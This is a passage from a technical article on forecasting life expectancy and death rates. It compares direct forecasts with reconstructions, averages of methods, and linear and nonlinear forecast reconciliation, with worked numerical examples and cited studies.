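| 30–44 | 0.433 | 0.935 |
| 45–59 | 0.299 | 0.894 |
| 60–74 | 0.236 | 0.468 |
| 75–89 | 0.175 | 0.391 |
| 90–100 | 0.112 | 0.356 |

The weighting gives a lot of influence to children and young adults, who are numerous but rarely die. For a pension fund, the rows from age 60 upward matter most. In those rows, the reconstruction's errors are two to three times the flow field's, but much smaller than its own errors for children. The two methods forecast the difference between women's and men's log death rates at ages 75–89 almost equally well, with errors of 0.096 and 0.106.

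At horizons of one to five years, the reconstruction started from the better forecast of e0, with an error of 1.1 years against 3.0, yet its error by age was larger, at 1.291 against 0.225. Clark concludes that the loss is structural, because nobody can recover about 200 death rates from one number.

The direction of the errors is consistent with sensitivities that were wrong for the period. The reconstructed death rates were on average about a tenth of the true rates for girls under one, and about 70% too high for women aged 45–59. A model that assigns too much of the improvement to children can still reach the right e0 by making child mortality implausibly low.

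But Clark's figures suggest that much of the error comes from this implementation. When he gave his program the correct e0, its average error in log death rates was 0.094 across six countries. The UN's software had an error of 0.221 for Sweden with single years of age, and 0.097 with five-year age groups. With 10 to 12 years lost per death, as in Sweden since the 1950s, an error of 1.1 years in e0 corresponds to death rates that are wrong by roughly 10% at every age. Together, these two sources would give an error of perhaps 0.2, far below 1.291.

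The errors by horizon support the same conclusion. The reconstruction's error was larger at one to five years than at 26–50, where it was 0.856, although forecasts normally get less accurate at longer horizons. This is partly because the mix of forecasts changes with the horizon, and probably also because the reconstructed rates did not start from the latest observed ones. Death rates at most ages change by only a few per cent a year, so a reconstruction that started from the observed rates could hardly be wrong by a factor of 3.6 within five years.

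The test with the correct e0 covered few countries, and death rates are easier to rebuild for a known year than for one decades ahead. The test is therefore good evidence that a reconstruction can go badly wrong, but it does not establish how much accuracy a careful reconstruction must lose.

### Averaging the two forecasts

A forecaster can use both routes by adding component data to a model of the aggregate, as Hendry and Hubrich do. Otherwise, the simplest way is to average the two forecasts, which helps most when their errors have opposite signs. In the invented example below, with errors in years, the direct forecasts are too high and the indirect ones too low.

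| Country | Direct forecast | Indirect forecast | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.5 | −2.0 | +0.25 |
| B | +1.0 | −3.0 | −1.00 |
| C | +3.0 | −0.5 | +1.25 |
| Bias | +2.17 | −1.83 | +0.17 |
| Mean absolute error | 2.17 | 1.83 | 0.83 |

The average is more than twice as accurate as the better of the two methods. If the indirect errors had the same sizes but were all positive, the average would have a mean absolute error of 2.0, halfway between those of the two methods. Averaging can never give a larger error than this midpoint, but it beats the better method only if some of the errors offset each other.

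In Clark's test, the Bayesian model and Lee–Carter had opposite biases. But in Shang's ten-year forecasts for men, the random walk with drift and Lee–Miller were both too low, so averaging them could not remove the bias.

Shang combined those two methods, weighting each in inverse proportion to its mean absolute error over an earlier 20-year period. If the past errors are 0.4 and 0.6 years, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. One year ahead, the combination was practically no better than the random walk alone. The table shows the errors, in years, of forecasts made ten years ahead, with every country counted equally. Its last row, calculated from the published country results, uses whichever of the two methods turned out to be more accurate in each country.

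| Forecast | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift (direct) | 0.458 | 0.959 |
| Lee–Miller (indirect) | 0.426 | 0.995 |
| Weighted combination | 0.326 | 0.873 |
| Better method in each country, chosen afterwards | 0.337 | 0.873 |

The combination's error was 24% lower than the better single method's for women and 9% lower for men. But the last two rows are almost the same, so picking the right method for each country would give nearly all of this gain. In 18 of the 28 populations, the combined error is within 0.0001 years of the better method's error, which is hard to reconcile with weights that should always give both methods some influence. Weights based only on earlier data should also have favoured the wrong method in some countries. The published gain is therefore probably larger than a forecaster could have achieved in advance.

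Adding more methods made the results worse. An equally weighted average of all 14 methods had errors of 0.626 years for women and 1.363 for men, and weighting the methods by past accuracy reduced the errors only to 0.530 and 1.313. Many of the 14 were inaccurate variants of Lee–Carter and Hyndman–Ullah that underestimated life expectancy, so their errors did not cancel.

Studies of population forecasts give some independent support for averaging. According to Shang, Ahlburg (1998) averaged forecasts of American births from an economic model and the Census Bureau's cohort-component model, and the combined forecasts had an average percentage error 15% lower than the bureau's. Smith and Shahidullah (1995) found that a simple average of four extrapolations for small areas was as accurate as the best of the four. A forecaster who does not know in advance which method will be best may value matching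 its accuracy more than a small gain in accuracy.

### Making the forecasts agree

An averaged forecast of e0 no longer matches the death rates from the indirect route. Reconciliation adjusts all the forecasts together so that they agree, changing the least reliable ones most.

For a plain sum, the calculation is short. Let â be the direct forecast of the total and ŷᵢ the forecast of component i, and let their errors be independent, with variances vₐ and vᵢ. The gap to close is g = â − Σŷᵢ, and V is the sum of all the variances, including vₐ. The adjusted forecasts are

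new total = â − g × vₐ / V

new component i = ŷᵢ + g × vᵢ / V

Suppose a forecaster expects 40,000 births to women under 30 and 50,000 to older women, but a direct forecast gives a total of 96,000, which is 6,000 more than the sum of the two groups. With births measured in thousands, suppose the variances are 9 for the younger group, 3 for the older group and 4 for the total, so their sum V is 16. The total falls by 6,000 × 4/16 = 1,500, to 94,500. Births to younger women rise by about 3,400 to 43,400, and births to older women rise by about 1,100 to 51,100, so the two groups now add up to the total.

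When errors are correlated, the same idea needs matrices. If ŷ contains all the forecasts, W contains the variances and covariances of their errors, and C is chosen so that Cy = 0 whenever the figures agree, then

reconciled forecasts = ŷ − WC′(CWC′)⁻¹Cŷ

Cobb (2018), in *Improving Underlying Scenarios for Aggregate Forecasts*, proposes a version of reconciliation that changes each component in proportion to its size when all components are equally reliable. He argues for reconciliation because direct forecasts are more accurate in some situations and summed forecasts in others, and because using only the direct forecast discards any information the components contain about each other. In tests on consumer prices in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, his method used the more accurate forecasts to improve the others.

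When the constraint is linear and squared errors are measured relative to W, the reconciled forecasts as a set are always at least as close to the outcome as the original forecasts. The forecast of the total can still get worse. If actual births are 45,000 and 52,000, the two component errors shrink from 5,000 and 2,000 to about 1,600 and 900, but the error in the total grows from 1,000 to 2,500. A planner who needs only the total may therefore be better off with the original forecast.

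Reconciliation is also not always more accurate than simple addition. Shang and Haberman compared the two on 168 series of Japanese death rates, divided by sex, region and prefecture, at horizons of 1 to 15 years. Forecasting the smallest groups and combining the results was the most accurate method.

### Reconciling life expectancy with death rates

The linear formula does not work for life expectancy, because e0 is not a fixed weighted sum of death rates. A forecaster could approximate e0 with such a sum, using the effect of a small change in each rate as its weight, but the approximation fails when the gap is large. In the four-group table, the death rate at 80 and over is 0.12 and the average time left at 80 is 8.3 years. Raising that average to 11.1 years requires a rate of 0.09. The linear approximation gives a rate of 0.08, which would raise the average to 12.5 years.

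Girolimetto, Panagiotelis and colleagues (2025), in *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints*, extended the method to such formulas. Their forecaster searches numerically for the figures z that satisfy the formula exactly and are as close as possible to the original forecasts, which means minimising

(z − ŷ)′W⁻¹(z − ŷ)

For life expectancy, the condition would be that e0 in z equals the e0 calculated from the death rates in z using the life table.

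Reconciliation is not guaranteed to improve the forecasts when the formula is nonlinear. The combinations of figures that satisfy a linear formula lie on a flat surface, and moving the forecasts to the nearest point on it brings them closer to every point on the surface, including the true one. On a curved surface, the nearest point may be further from the truth than the original forecasts were. The risk is greatest when the surface bends sharply and the forecasts already nearly agree. In simulations, Girolimetto and colleagues found that reconciliation still improved the forecasts at least 79% of the time in the hardest cases with a ratio.

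They also tested the method on deaths, population and death rates for American men in nine regions. Each death rate had to equal deaths divided by population. Taking logarithms would make this constraint linear, but the regional deaths also had to add up to the national total, and that constraint would become non-linear. The forecasts of death rates came from the Lee–Carter model, and those of deaths and population came from ARIMA models. The table shows the errors in death rates relative to the Lee–Carter forecasts.

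| Forecast of death rates | 1 year | Up to 5 years | Up to 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast deaths divided by forecast population | 0.498 | 0.800 | 1.003 |
| All forecasts reconciled | 0.477 | 0.743 | 0.923 |

Reconciliation more than halved the error one year ahead, but dividing forecast deaths by forecast population did almost as well. Most of that gain probably came from avoiding an initial error in the Lee–Carter rates. The results for horizons up to ten years are better evidence for using both sources, because the reconciled forecasts had an error about 8% below that of either source alone.

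The choice of weights also affected accuracy. In a similar test with forecasts of Australian unemployment rates 24 months ahead, weighting by the variance of past errors cut the error by 2%, while treating all the series as equally reliable raised it by 12%.

*Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (Biswas, Zambon and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods for a planner who needs a range of outcomes. The first simulates many sets of forecasts and moves each set to the nearest point that satisfies the formula. The second treats the direct forecast as an imprecise measurement of the aggregate and uses it to update the component forecasts. The second method was more accurate overall and much faster.

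Nobody in these studies applied the updating method to life expectancy, but the four-group example shows how it could work. Suppose the Lee–Carter index has a forecast of −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. This corresponds to an e0 of 80.8 years, with a standard deviation of about 1.2, because e0 rises by about 2.4 years when the index falls by 1. A direct forecast gives 83.2 years, also with a standard deviation of 1.2. Three steps combine them:

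1. Find how strongly the index should respond to a surprise in e0. The covariance between the index and e0 is −2.4 × 0.5² = −0.6. The total variance of the gap between the two e0 forecasts is 1.2² + 1.2² = 2.88. The response is −0.6 / 2.88, or −0.21 for each year of difference.
2. Multiply by the gap of 2.4 years, which lowers the index by 0.5, to −1.5.
3. Calculate death rates and e0 from the new index. These are the rates in the first future at the start of this section, and e0 is 82.0.

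The combined forecast is halfway between the two forecasts, as it should be when they are equally reliable, and the adjusted death rates reproduce it. If every age had its own forecast, the adjustment would be largest at the ages where the log death rate is most uncertain and has the largest effect on e0.

The calculation also reduces the standard deviation of e0 from 1.2 years to about 0.85. That reduction is too large, because Biswas and colleagues assume that the errors of the direct and component forecasts are independent of each other. Both e0 forecasts here depend on the same mortality history, and an unexpected medical advance would make both too low. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation falls only to 1.14 years. A pension fund that relied on the smaller figure would hold too little money in reserve.
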